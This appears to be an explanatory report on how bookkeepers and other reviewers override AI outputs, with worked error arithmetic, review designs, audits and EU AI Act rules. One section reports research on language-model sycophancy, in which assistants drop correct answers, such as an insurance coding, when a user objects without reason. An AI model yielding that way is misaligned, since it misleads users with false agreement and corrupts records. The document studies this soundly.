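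The trial shows that the programme worked, but not whether the software or the advisers were responsible. Schechtman and colleagues therefore examined records of 5,269 meetings, in which five advisers had noted which of 20 listed actions they took, such as telling a student to change her schedule or see a careers counsellor. The researchers tested whether students who looked alike in the university's data but received different advice later had different results. If advisers had chosen actions using only that data, and the actions had no effect, the results should not differ in this way.

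Five common kinds of action passed this test, and the researchers estimate that advisers "plausibly" used knowledge the software lacked to target about two in three of their actions. The advisers' notes support this, since they mention money problems, career plans and other personal circumstances.

An action can pass the test for reasons other than expert targeting. Suppose advisers send students who mention money troubles to the financial aid office, and those students drop out more often than others with similar records. The advisers have used private information, but the test doesn't show that they helped. An action that benefits everyone equally would also pass, even if advisers chose students for it at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind alone can't establish expert targeting.

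The study didn't measure overrides either. The researchers didn't have the software's past risk scores, so they couldn't tell when an adviser had disagreed with it. The study provides evidence that people who talk to students learn things a database doesn't contain, but much weaker evidence that they use this knowledge to correct an algorithm's mistakes.

### Doctors, AI and guidelines

Doctors also often have private information, but they may not combine it well with an algorithm's advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average. Angelova and colleagues report that the predictions helped only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the case. This fits the disappointing average result for human–AI combinations in the meta-analysis by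 Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), mentioned earlier.

Medical guidelines are also general rules that a doctor can overrule for a particular patient. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others of treatment for atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. Doctors have good reason to choose well for their own families, so some of these departures may reflect expertise.

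Doctors can also overreact to a recent bad experience, as the judges did. In Singh's study of childbirth, a doctor whose patient had complications in one type of delivery, vaginal or caesarean, became more likely to choose the other type for the next patient. These switches led to worse results.

All of this research dates from 2024 or earlier, and the work on guidelines and childbirth didn't involve AI. These findings may be a poor guide to how doctors use the more accurate systems now available.

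### Which lessons carry over to accounting?

Judges and hiring managers predict what someone will do, while a bookkeeper who codes a payment usually has to find out a fact. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points out that researchers have mostly studied algorithm aversion in prediction tasks and automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find the right answer. If accounting follows the same pattern, wrong overrides should be more of a problem for estimates, such as how much a customer will fail to pay, and wrong acceptances should be more of a problem for account codes. But this is a pattern in what researchers chose to study, and nobody has tested it on accountants.

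A bookkeeper also has a better chance than a judge of confirming her doubts. Her situation is probably closest to that of the call workers, who caught errors by looking at accurate records that the software had misread. She might similarly open an invoice and find that the software had misread the supplier's name.

The bail study shows that extra information can also do harm. The weaker judges treated an out-of-state address as a warning sign even though it predicted little. A bookkeeper might distrust the codes that software assigns to foreign suppliers' payments, although it handles them as well as any others.

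Judges had more room for error than a reviewer of good accounting software does. About 13.8% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release would have misbehaved. If detaining someone harmless is as bad as releasing someone who misbehaves, a judge who caught 60% of those who would misbehave could wrongly detain up to 9.6% of the rest before doing more harm than good. The equivalent limit in the main accounting example is 1.22%. Judges also had less room for error when the software was better. When Angelova and colleagues compared them with a more sophisticated algorithm, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

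Skill is likely to vary among accountants as well. Suppose ten reviewers each check 1,000 entries, 20 of them wrong, and each corrects 12 errors. Nine reviewers wrongly change 2.2% of the correct entries (*f*), and the tenth wrongly changes 0.2%. Together they raise the number of errors from 200 to 276, but the tenth reviewer cuts the errors in her batch from 20 to about ten. A firm that looked only at the total might stop all ten from making changes and lose her corrections.

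In this example the best reviewer makes the fewest changes, as the better hiring managers did. Among the judges, however, the number of overrides didn't predict performance. A firm that rewards reviewers for leaving entries alone could favour someone who misses errors over someone who finds them. The firm can tell them apart only by checking their decisions against the correct codes.

Reviewers also need the same information to improve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in one laboratory study, ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told after each prediction whether they had been right. In studies without immediate feedback, people were considerably less accurate. A judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and she never learns what the people she detained would have done. An accountant could often learn within minutes whether she was right,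 since the invoice or contract already exists, but only if someone looks it up and tells her.

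## What does a language model do when a user rejects its correct answer?

Unlike most software, a chat assistant built on a language model responds when a user overrides it, and it may replace its correct answer with a wrong one.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks such an assistant how to record the $12,000 insurance premium. It answers that the payment belongs in Prepaid Insurance because the policy covers the next twelve months. She replies that this is wrong and that insurance is an expense. Although she has given it no new facts, the assistant apologises and changes the code to Insurance Expense. The ledger now has the same error as if she had recoded the payment herself. She may also feel surer of her mistake, because the assistant seems to have reconsidered and agreed with her. If the firm logs only the assistant's final answer, the log will show that she accepted the code the software proposed,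 and her override will not appear.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the cost of accuracy.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers train assistants partly on human approval. People compare two responses to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people will like, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. If people tend to choose responses that agree with the user, the assistant learns to agree.

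Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of these comparisons. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, although people also favoured truthful responses. The researchers then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an early AI assistant from Anthropic, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured agreement 45% of the time.

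Approval may not be the only cause. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 before this stage of its training began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. That training includes imitating example responses as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that approval alone is the cause.

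### Giving way and changing for a reason

An assistant should change its answer when the user supplies a fact that makes that answer wrong. For example, Prepaid Insurance is wrong if the bookkeeper replies that the business uses the cash basis or that the policy covers the owner's house.

An objection without a reason is weaker evidence, but it can still be useful. The reviewer in the main example is right about 120 of the 218 entries she wants to change. The assistant can't tell from her objection alone whether this entry is one of the 120, but it can recheck the policy dates and keep its answer if they still support it.

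Some tests count warranted and unwarranted changes of answer together. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three commercial models on mathematics and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases. That total combines changes from wrong to right, about 44% of all cases, with changes from right to wrong, about 15%. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a newer test, criticises SycEval for giving warranted and unwarranted changes the same label.

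Changes from wrong to right answers are also hard to interpret. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the SycEval method, in which the objection to a wrong answer argues for the right one. A model that agreed with every user would therefore correct all its mistakes. The strongest objections in SycEval also contained invented citations, so a model that changed its answer had been given what looked like evidence. An assistant would need access to the insurance policy, not just the conversation, to check a false claim about the policy's dates.

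### Counting changes in both directions

In a cleaner test, the researcher asks the model a question with a known answer, records its response, objects without giving a reason, and records its final answer. The researcher then calculates the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right. These two rates correspond to *f* and *d* for a human reviewer. Using only the first rate would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answers, even the wrong ones.

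Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" All five sometimes abandoned correct answers, even after stating high confidence in them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers measured these admissions separately from changes to the answer.

In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues ran 67,640 conversations with ten models on seven tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. GPT-4 gave up about 10% of its correct answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up 55%. All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but some of those changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

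Accuracy fell by about 7 points when the user asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by about 23 when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?" The bookkeeper's reply about the premium is more like the second, and it also names the code she wants. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. If accounting assistants behave the same way, a high confidence score will not make them less likely to give up a correct code when a user insists on a different one.

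### Room to think again

More recent work suggests that an objection can also help. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and limited the length of their replies to the objection. The table shows approximate counts for one model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 exam-style questions. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Reply of up to 96 tokens | Reply of up to 1,024 tokens |
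|---|---|---|
| Right before the objection | 658 | 660 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 55 | 90 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 42 | 147 |
| Right after the objection | 645 | 717 |

When the model had room to work through the question again, it changed more correct answers to wrong ones but also corrected many more wrong answers. The FlipFlop experiment capped replies at 200 tokens, and half of the models' replies to the objection were no longer than 36 words, so longer replies might have produced more corrections. But short replies probably don't explain why the older models abandoned so many correct answers, because longer replies in Lee's tests hardly reduced how often models did this and sometimes increased it.

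*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from conversational question answering, where empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not help them correct wrong ones. The question format could explain some of the difference. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers, so it was doing more than guessing, but a guess is much less likely to be right when a business has 66 account codes.

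Lee also derives a break-even rule for objections, which has the same form as the earlier condition for review. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, objecting to every answer raises accuracy only if fewer than about 76% of the model's first answers are right. If accounting software that is right 98% of the time responded to objections in the same way, objecting to each of 10,000 entries would correct about 86 errors and introduce about 1,330.

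In the tests, researchers object to every answer, right or wrong, whereas a competent bookkeeper objects mostly when something looks odd. If the reviewer in the main example objected to her usual 218 entries and accepted whatever the assistant then decided, the assistant would spoil about 13 of the 98 correct entries and fix about 52 of the 120 incorrect ones. That would leave 161 errors, compared with 178 if the assistant simply did as she asked. There would be fewer errors because the assistant would keep most of the correct entries, although it would also reject more than half of her good corrections.

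Making a model less likely to change its answers does not necessarily make it more accurate. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning first, Lee altered the model's internal calculations so that it never gave up a correct answer. However, the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not change.

These figures may not apply to the assistants that accountants now use. Lee's models have at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and predate 2026, and the FlipFlop models are older still. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes meant to reduce sycophancy. A firm could get a more useful figure by running the test on its own assistant, using entries whose correct codes the firm has already established. The test should include objections that name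 a wrong code, as a mistaken bookkeeper would.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should handle disagreement with a user. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version says the assistant should not say yes to everything and may push back politely when a request would harm the user's interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic* quotes the aim of making the model a "firm sounding board".

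*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, separates carrying out a request from agreeing with it. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone, as a breach of honesty. It also says Claude should respect decisions that are the user's to make. In one of its examples, a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude considers wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug as the user wishes.

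This would let Claude post the premium payment to Insurance Expense on the bookkeeper's instruction, as long as it did not tell her that the code was right. The answer could be different if her employer had set up the assistant with an accounting policy that treats annual premiums as prepaid, because Askell and colleagues want Claude generally to favour the instructions of the business that deploys it when they conflict with a user's. The guidance on respecting users' choices also does not oblige Claude to help someone mislead a lender or the tax authority.

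Both companies present these documents as aims that their models may not always meet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which they call a "north star". Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

Firms can write their own instructions, but these may have little effect. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of correct answers it abandoned after short replies went from 7.9% to 7.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models may follow such an instruction better.

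### Disagreeing once

The assistant could apply this guidance by stating its disagreement and the evidence once, then leaving the decision to the person. For the premium, it could reply that it still thinks Prepaid Insurance is correct because the policy runs for twelve months from 1 December and the business uses accrual accounting. It could add that it will use Insurance Expense if she confirms the change.

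This prevents the false second opinion, because the bookkeeper can see that the software's answer has not changed. She also has a date she can check against the policy. If she has information the assistant lacks, such as whose house the policy covers, she can still make the change. An assistant that blocked every change would block that correction too.

The value of stating the evidence depends on which changes it persuades her to drop. If she drops half of her 98 mistaken changes and a tenth of her 120 good ones, the books end up with 141 errors instead of 178. But if the assistant's explanations sound equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, she might drop a quarter of each, and the total would rise to about 184. These shares are assumptions, because none of these experiments measured them among bookkeepers. Reading 218 short replies at 15 seconds each would add a little under an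 hour to her 66.5 hours of work.

The model also has to make its disagreement plain. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people sometimes took a model's pushback as neutral or as agreement. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, although it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. A bookkeeper who reads "You're right" may stop reading and miss that the assistant has kept Prepaid Insurance as its answer.

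When the person is wrong and stays unconvinced, the mistake goes into the books, and software that learns from corrections may repeat it. If the firm has kept the assistant's objection with the entry, a colleague who reviews it in January can read why the software chose Prepaid Insurance and check the policy dates, rather than having to work out the mistake from the accounts alone.

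## Which ways of arranging review reduce wrong overrides?

An assistant that explains why it disagrees may stop a reviewer from making a mistaken change, but she still has to look at every entry. A business can also show her fewer entries, ask for evidence before she changes one, or have someone check her changes afterwards. These arrangements may reduce wrong overrides, but they also affect how many machine errors stay in the books and how long the work takes.

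### Reviewing only the entries the software doubts

The software in the main example gets 200 of 10,000 entries wrong, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors she sees. If her *f* is 2% and she reviews everything, the books end up with 276 errors.

Suppose instead that she reviews only the 1,000 entries with the lowest confidence scores, and that these contain 70% of the errors. She corrects 84 of the 140 incorrect entries and wrongly overrides about 17 of the 860 correct ones. With the 56 errors she misses and the 60 in entries nobody reviews, about 133 entries end up wrong.

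| | Wrong overrides | Machine errors left | Total errors | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 200 | none |
| Review of everything | 196 | 80 | 276 | 71 hours |
| Review of the least confident 10% | 17 | 116 | 133 | 11 hours |

As before, the times are based on 20 seconds to inspect an entry and three minutes to change one. Reviewing only the doubtful entries leaves 36 more machine errors than reviewing everything, but it avoids about 179 wrong overrides. Judged by errors alone, full review would be better only if a missed machine error did about five times as much harm as an error the reviewer introduced.

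She could also use some of the 60 hours she saves to open invoices. If spending two minutes on each doubtful entry raised her *d* to 80% and lowered her *f* to 1%, total errors would fall to about 97, and she would still finish in about 39 hours.

The 70% is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if the 1,000 entries contain at least 33 of the 200 errors. If the scores had no relation to the errors, the 1,000 entries would contain only about 20, and her review would raise the total to 208.

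### Where to set the cut-off

A firm can work out which entries to review from the reviewer's own rates. If an entry has a probability *q* of being right, review corrects an error with probability (1 − *q*)*d* and introduces one with probability *qf*. Review therefore reduces the expected number of errors when:

*q* < *d*/(*d* + *f*)

With a *d* of 60% and an *f* of 2%, the cut-off is 96.8%. In the example, the doubtful entries are right 86% of the time and the others 99.3% of the time, so only the doubtful entries fall below it. A more careful reviewer with an *f* of 1% could usefully check any entries that are right less than 98.4% of the time.

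Including the cost of review lowers the cut-off. If a check costs *c* and an error costs *L*, whoever makes it, the condition becomes *q* < (*d* − *c*/*L*)/(*d* + *f*). When a check costs 50 cents, the cut-off is about 95% for $50 errors and about 81% for $5 errors. Lonkar uses a similar formula and also concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields whose errors have different consequences.

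### Confidently wrong about one client

These cut-offs treat the confidence score as the probability that an entry is right. That is reasonable on average if the score is well calibrated, but the score can still be far off for a particular client.

Confidence scores can be accurate overall but unreliable for one client. Suppose an accounting firm's software gives a score of 99% to 100 entries for each of 50 clients. If 50 of these 5,000 entries are wrong, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But all 50 errors could belong to one client that treats software subscriptions differently from the rest. The software would then be wrong on half of that client's 100 entries, and a reviewer who checks only low scores would miss them all. Lonkar warns that the usual measure of calibration can hide such errors and recommends reporting it separately for each category of document. A firm could do the same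 for each client, and review a new client's high-scoring entries too until it has enough results to judge the scores.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Software that gave every entry in the main example a score of 98% would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would be useless for choosing what to review. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in models that judge online posts. In one test, a model called Laya performed competitively on a standard measure of how well confidence matches outcomes, but its confidence scores were a weak guide to which of its decisions were correct. Another model, Jev, was consistently more accurate on the cases where it was more confident. An accounting firm should therefore check what share of its software's errors get low scores.

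### Does it work when people do the reviewing?

The best test of confidence-based review comes from fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) first asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants could look things up online, and they saw the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated.

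People did better than the model when its prediction was uncertain. When the model gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

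In a second stage, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the model's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide every case with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The model decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% |
| The model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |

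Letting the model decide the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people the estimate and letting them decide everything, and by 1.6 points compared with leaving every case to the model. Both differences were statistically significant. The 0.2-point difference between the last two arrangements was not, so a firm might lose little by having its reviewers code doubtful entries without seeing the software's suggestion. That would take longer but give the firm an independent answer to compare with the software's.

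The experiment did not involve accountants, and GPT-4o was right only about 73% of the time. People have less to add when the software is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. But an accountant who has the invoice may add more than a member of the public with a search engine.

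In the earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded that cases should go either to the doctor or to the AI, and rarely to a doctor assisted by AI, unless doctors' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected.

One danger of alerting people when software is unsure is that they then work differently. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) tested a system that withheld predictions likely to be wrong and notified clinicians that it was doing so. This undid part of the harm that wrong predictions had caused. But when the system withheld a prediction, clinicians missed significantly more conditions that needed treatment than when working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

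A bookkeeper might instead react to a "low confidence" label by changing entries too readily. In the example, her review of the doubtful entries stops being useful if the label raises her *f* on them from 2% to about 10%. A firm can't assume the rates it measured during full review will still hold when staff see only doubtful entries.

### Asking for a source

A firm could require reviewers to attach the invoice, contract or message that supports any change they make to an entry. The reviewer who moved the $12,000 premium to Insurance Expense would have had to open the policy, and would have seen that it covered twelve months. A reviewer who knew that the policy was for the owner's house could attach the owner's message saying so.

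Requiring a document to support each change should work better than just discouraging changes, because a document can help the reviewer tell good corrections from bad ones. A free-text reason is easier to supply but also easier to make up, and the forecasters made up reasons for random movements in sales. A reviewer could write "looks like an expense" and complete the form without resolving any doubt.

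Huang and colleagues propose a procedure for accounting judgements that includes both kinds of evidence. The model's claims would link to their sources, and the accountant would record why she accepted or rejected the advice. They warn that compulsory checks can take up scarce time and become a formality. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a requirement reduces accountants' wrong overrides.

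If reviewers must give a source only when they change a code, they may accept more wrong entries, because approving a doubtful entry would be the easiest way to get through the queue. For important entries, a firm could require a source whether the reviewer changes the code or keeps it. The firm also needs a way to record undocumented facts, such as what an owner said on the telephone, because otherwise the rule would block some of the reviewer's best corrections.

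### A second look at changes to confident entries

A firm that wants to review everything can concentrate its second checks on changes to high-confidence entries, where wrong overrides are most common. If *f* is 2%, the reviewer changes 215 of the 9,000 high-confidence entries, and about 179 of those changes (83%) are wrong. Of her 101 changes to the doubtful entries, 17 are wrong.

If a colleague checked the 215 changes and judged 90% of them correctly, he would restore about 161 correct entries and undo about four good corrections. The books would then contain 119 errors, compared with 276 without his check and 133 from reviewing only doubtful entries. At three minutes per change, the two people would spend 82 hours on the books, compared with 11 for that narrower review, or about five extra hours for each further error removed.

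The calculation assumes that the colleague looks at the evidence himself, not just at the bank line and the reviewer's new code.

A second AI system could do the check more cheaply, but it might share the first one's weaknesses. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), guidance on AI systems that work with little supervision, warns that a flaw in a model shared by several such systems can affect them all at once. No published test seems to have measured how a second review of high-confidence changes affects accountants' errors.

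### Explanations and contrasting cases

Explaining an automated output could prevent a wrong override. The post *Learning from Accountants* suggests showing the reviewer related past entries, such as last month's water bill to justify the code for this month's. It argues that an entry that looks similar but received a different code can be more convincing.

For the insurance premium, the software might show last December's annual premium, coded to Prepaid Insurance, next to a monthly premium coded to Insurance Expense. The reviewer could see that the two premiums cover different periods and then check the dates on the new policy. The same examples would help her notice when the software had wrongly coded an annual premium as an expense, so showing them could reduce both wrong overrides and wrong acceptances.

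The post describes finding good contrasting cases as an open research problem and reports no test of them. Past entries can also mislead reviewers. If a reviewer wrongly recoded last year's premium and nobody noticed, the software would present her mistake as a precedent.

Evidence about explanations in general is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can change how much people rely on AI without making the person and the AI more accurate together. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out that when a model is confidently wrong, an explanation or other evidence may reveal an error that the confidence score does not. In one of the paper's tasks, using the model's confidence to choose between its answer and the person's gave the highest accuracy. The researchers calculated this from answers they had already collected,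 so it doesn't show how people would behave under that arrangement.

### Random audits

When people review only doubtful entries, the firm doesn't learn how many errors the rest contain. It can find out by having an expert recode a random sample of them without seeing the original codes.

In the example, the 9,000 unreviewed entries contain 60 errors, so a random sample of 300 would include about two. If a new tax rule tripled their error rate, the next sample would include about six, which should prompt the firm to take a larger sample and look for the cause. A small audit can detect large changes, but it can't establish that errors are very rare. Lonkar calculates that a firm would need to check about 2,995 critical items and find no errors before it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrong. That number is enough only if errors occur independently, which they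 don't when one supplier's invoices all cause the same mistake.

The audit should include entries the reviewer accepted as well as those she changed. Otherwise an inattentive reviewer who approves everything could look excellent, because she never makes a wrong override.

A firm can also use audit results to set the cut-off for review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method in which an organisation's experts evaluate a set of AI answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then uses their evaluations to release as many answers as possible without review while keeping the error rate among released answers under a fixed limit. For bookkeeping, the limit would apply to entries posted without review, and the firm would need to repeat the evaluation when its software or mix of clients changed.

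### Telling reviewers how they did

A reviewer rarely discovers her own wrong overrides, but an audit can show them to her. The most useful feedback would include the original code, her change, the correct code and the document that proves it. A bookkeeper who sees that she has recoded four annual premiums in the same way can correct the misunderstanding that caused all four errors.

Feedback needs to cover her missed errors too, or she may simply change less.

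Feedback may have only a limited effect on wrong overrides. In the fact-checking experiment, participants learned the right answer after every statement, but on average they still gave the model too little weight when it was confident. They may have needed a summary instead, such as "you disagreed with the model on 12 confident answers and were wrong on nine". The experiment did not include such summaries, and no study of accountants seems to have tested them.

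### What false flags cost

Software can also flag specific problems for a person to check, though some flags are false. A flag showing that an invoice amount differs from the amount in the books is more helpful than a low score, because the reviewer knows where to look.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of American food-assistance payments assumes that 80% of flags are real and that reviewers correct 80% of those. Each flag takes five minutes to check, so the 20 false flags in every 100 take an hour and 40 minutes. The table keeps the checking time the same but uses less favourable assumptions.

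| Flags that are real | Real errors corrected | Corrections per 100 flags | Minutes per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64 | 7.8 |
| 80% | 60% | 48 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 30 | 16.7 |

Chohlas-Wood varied the share of flagged real errors that reviewers corrected, but did not vary the share of false flags on its own. Under a 2025 law, states whose payment error rate is 6% or higher will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, and 27 jurisdictions were at or above that level in his data. Checking AI flags first and then searching the riskiest unflagged cases brought 26 of the 27 below 6% when reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors flagged, and 24 when they corrected 60%. In this arrangement, an error that reviewers fail to correct in a flagged case remains, because nobody searches that case again.

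Searching the riskiest cases without AI flags typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. This partly reflects the assumption that an ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds only half the time. If ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, the ratio fell to 2.8. If each flag took ten minutes to check instead of five, it fell to 4.2. The AI flags are simulated, and Chohlas-Wood says it remains an open question whether AI can identify these errors reliably enough.

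The simulation leaves out wrong overrides. Including them would probably make the searches without flags look even worse. Suppose one part in ten contains an error. A hundred ordinary checks would correct five errors in 1,000 minutes, or one every 200 minutes. If reviewers also made wrong changes to 2% of the 90 correct parts, the net gain would fall to about 3.2 errors, or one every 312 minutes. For flag checks, the time per net correction would rise only from 7.8 to 9.3 minutes if reviewers wrongly acted on half of the 20 false flags.

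But flags can't reveal everything. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI will miss income an applicant never reported, because nothing in the case file shows it. Accounting software has the same difficulty with a supplier's bill that nobody sent to the accounts department.

### Reasons to keep checking more widely

Finance chiefs often give accountability as the reason for having a person approve the software's work. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, who runs finance at the accounting-technology company Aptitude Software, says that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements". He wants a person to approve journal entries prepared by AI before he considers giving it more autonomy. His responsibility is a good reason to want control, but it doesn't show that checking every entry makes the statements more accurate. With an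 *f* of 2%, checking every entry would leave 276 errors instead of 133.

Fraud is a stronger reason, because someone who knows that the firm never looks at high-confidence entries can make a false invoice resemble a regular supplier's. Random audits and dividing the work between people both make it harder to predict which entries will go unchecked. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, tells CFO Upside that the employees who configure AI tools should not also approve the accounting results. KPMG warns that automated workflows can undermine this separation by combining roles that different people used to hold.

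A firm may also want to check large payments whatever their score, because one serious error could outweigh a hundred small ones. These checks need to be thorough. When an entry has a 99% chance of being right, a quick look by the reviewer in the example has a 0.6% chance of correcting an error and a 2% chance of introducing one, and both matter more when the payment is large. If reading the contract raises her *d* to 80% and lowers her *f* to 0.2%, the chances become 0.8% and 0.2%, and the check is useful. Payment approval can remain a separate step. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, would keep human approval or several independent authorisations for high-value and unusual payments.

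Finally, software may become less accurate over time. KPMG advises firms to monitor changes in a model's behaviour, and warns that an error in one automated task can spread to others. Suppose a change in how suppliers describe their invoices raises the number of errors among the 9,000 high-confidence entries from 60 to 300. Reviewing only doubtful entries would miss all of them. A reviewer with an *f* of 2% who checked all 9,000 would correct 180 errors but introduce 174, so full review would barely help. An audit that detects the change and leads someone to fix the software would reduce errors far more.

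None of these reasons requires the same person to inspect every entry and be able to change it at will. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on managing machine-learning systems, concludes that organisations should move towards selective human oversight. It also says researchers have not yet settled when a person should step in, who that person should be, or how to resolve disagreements between reviewers.

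### Audit standards and the EU's AI Act

The fraud standards described earlier, AS 2401 in the United States and the international ISA 240, require auditors to select and test journal entries because managers may manipulate them. Neither standard specifies what share of a business's automated entries its own staff must review.

A business that relies on human review as a control needs to show that the review took place. Quiambao says auditors must be able to see how the business made its decisions, whether the right people approved them and whether the controls worked. The reviewer must understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it. Posting fifty entries with one click records approval but gives little evidence of review. A log of the original code, the change, the reason and the source document would help both the auditor and a manager who wants to measure wrong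 overrides.

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. It does not mention algorithm aversion. It also doesn't require anyone to inspect every output or to override any particular one.

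These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley, a law firm, says that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

Even then, Article 14 probably won't apply to ordinary bookkeeping. INNOQ's summary of the Act's high-risk uses includes biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not coding or matching a company's transactions. Some related tasks could still fall under the Act. In the European Commission's examples, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan is high-risk, but one that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement of costs falls outside the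 public benefits category.

A firm that uses software to monitor its reviewers should take more care, because the list of high-risk uses also covers AI that monitors workers' performance. Software that scores each bookkeeper's overrides and informs decisions about her job might count as high-risk, even though the software that codes the transactions does not.
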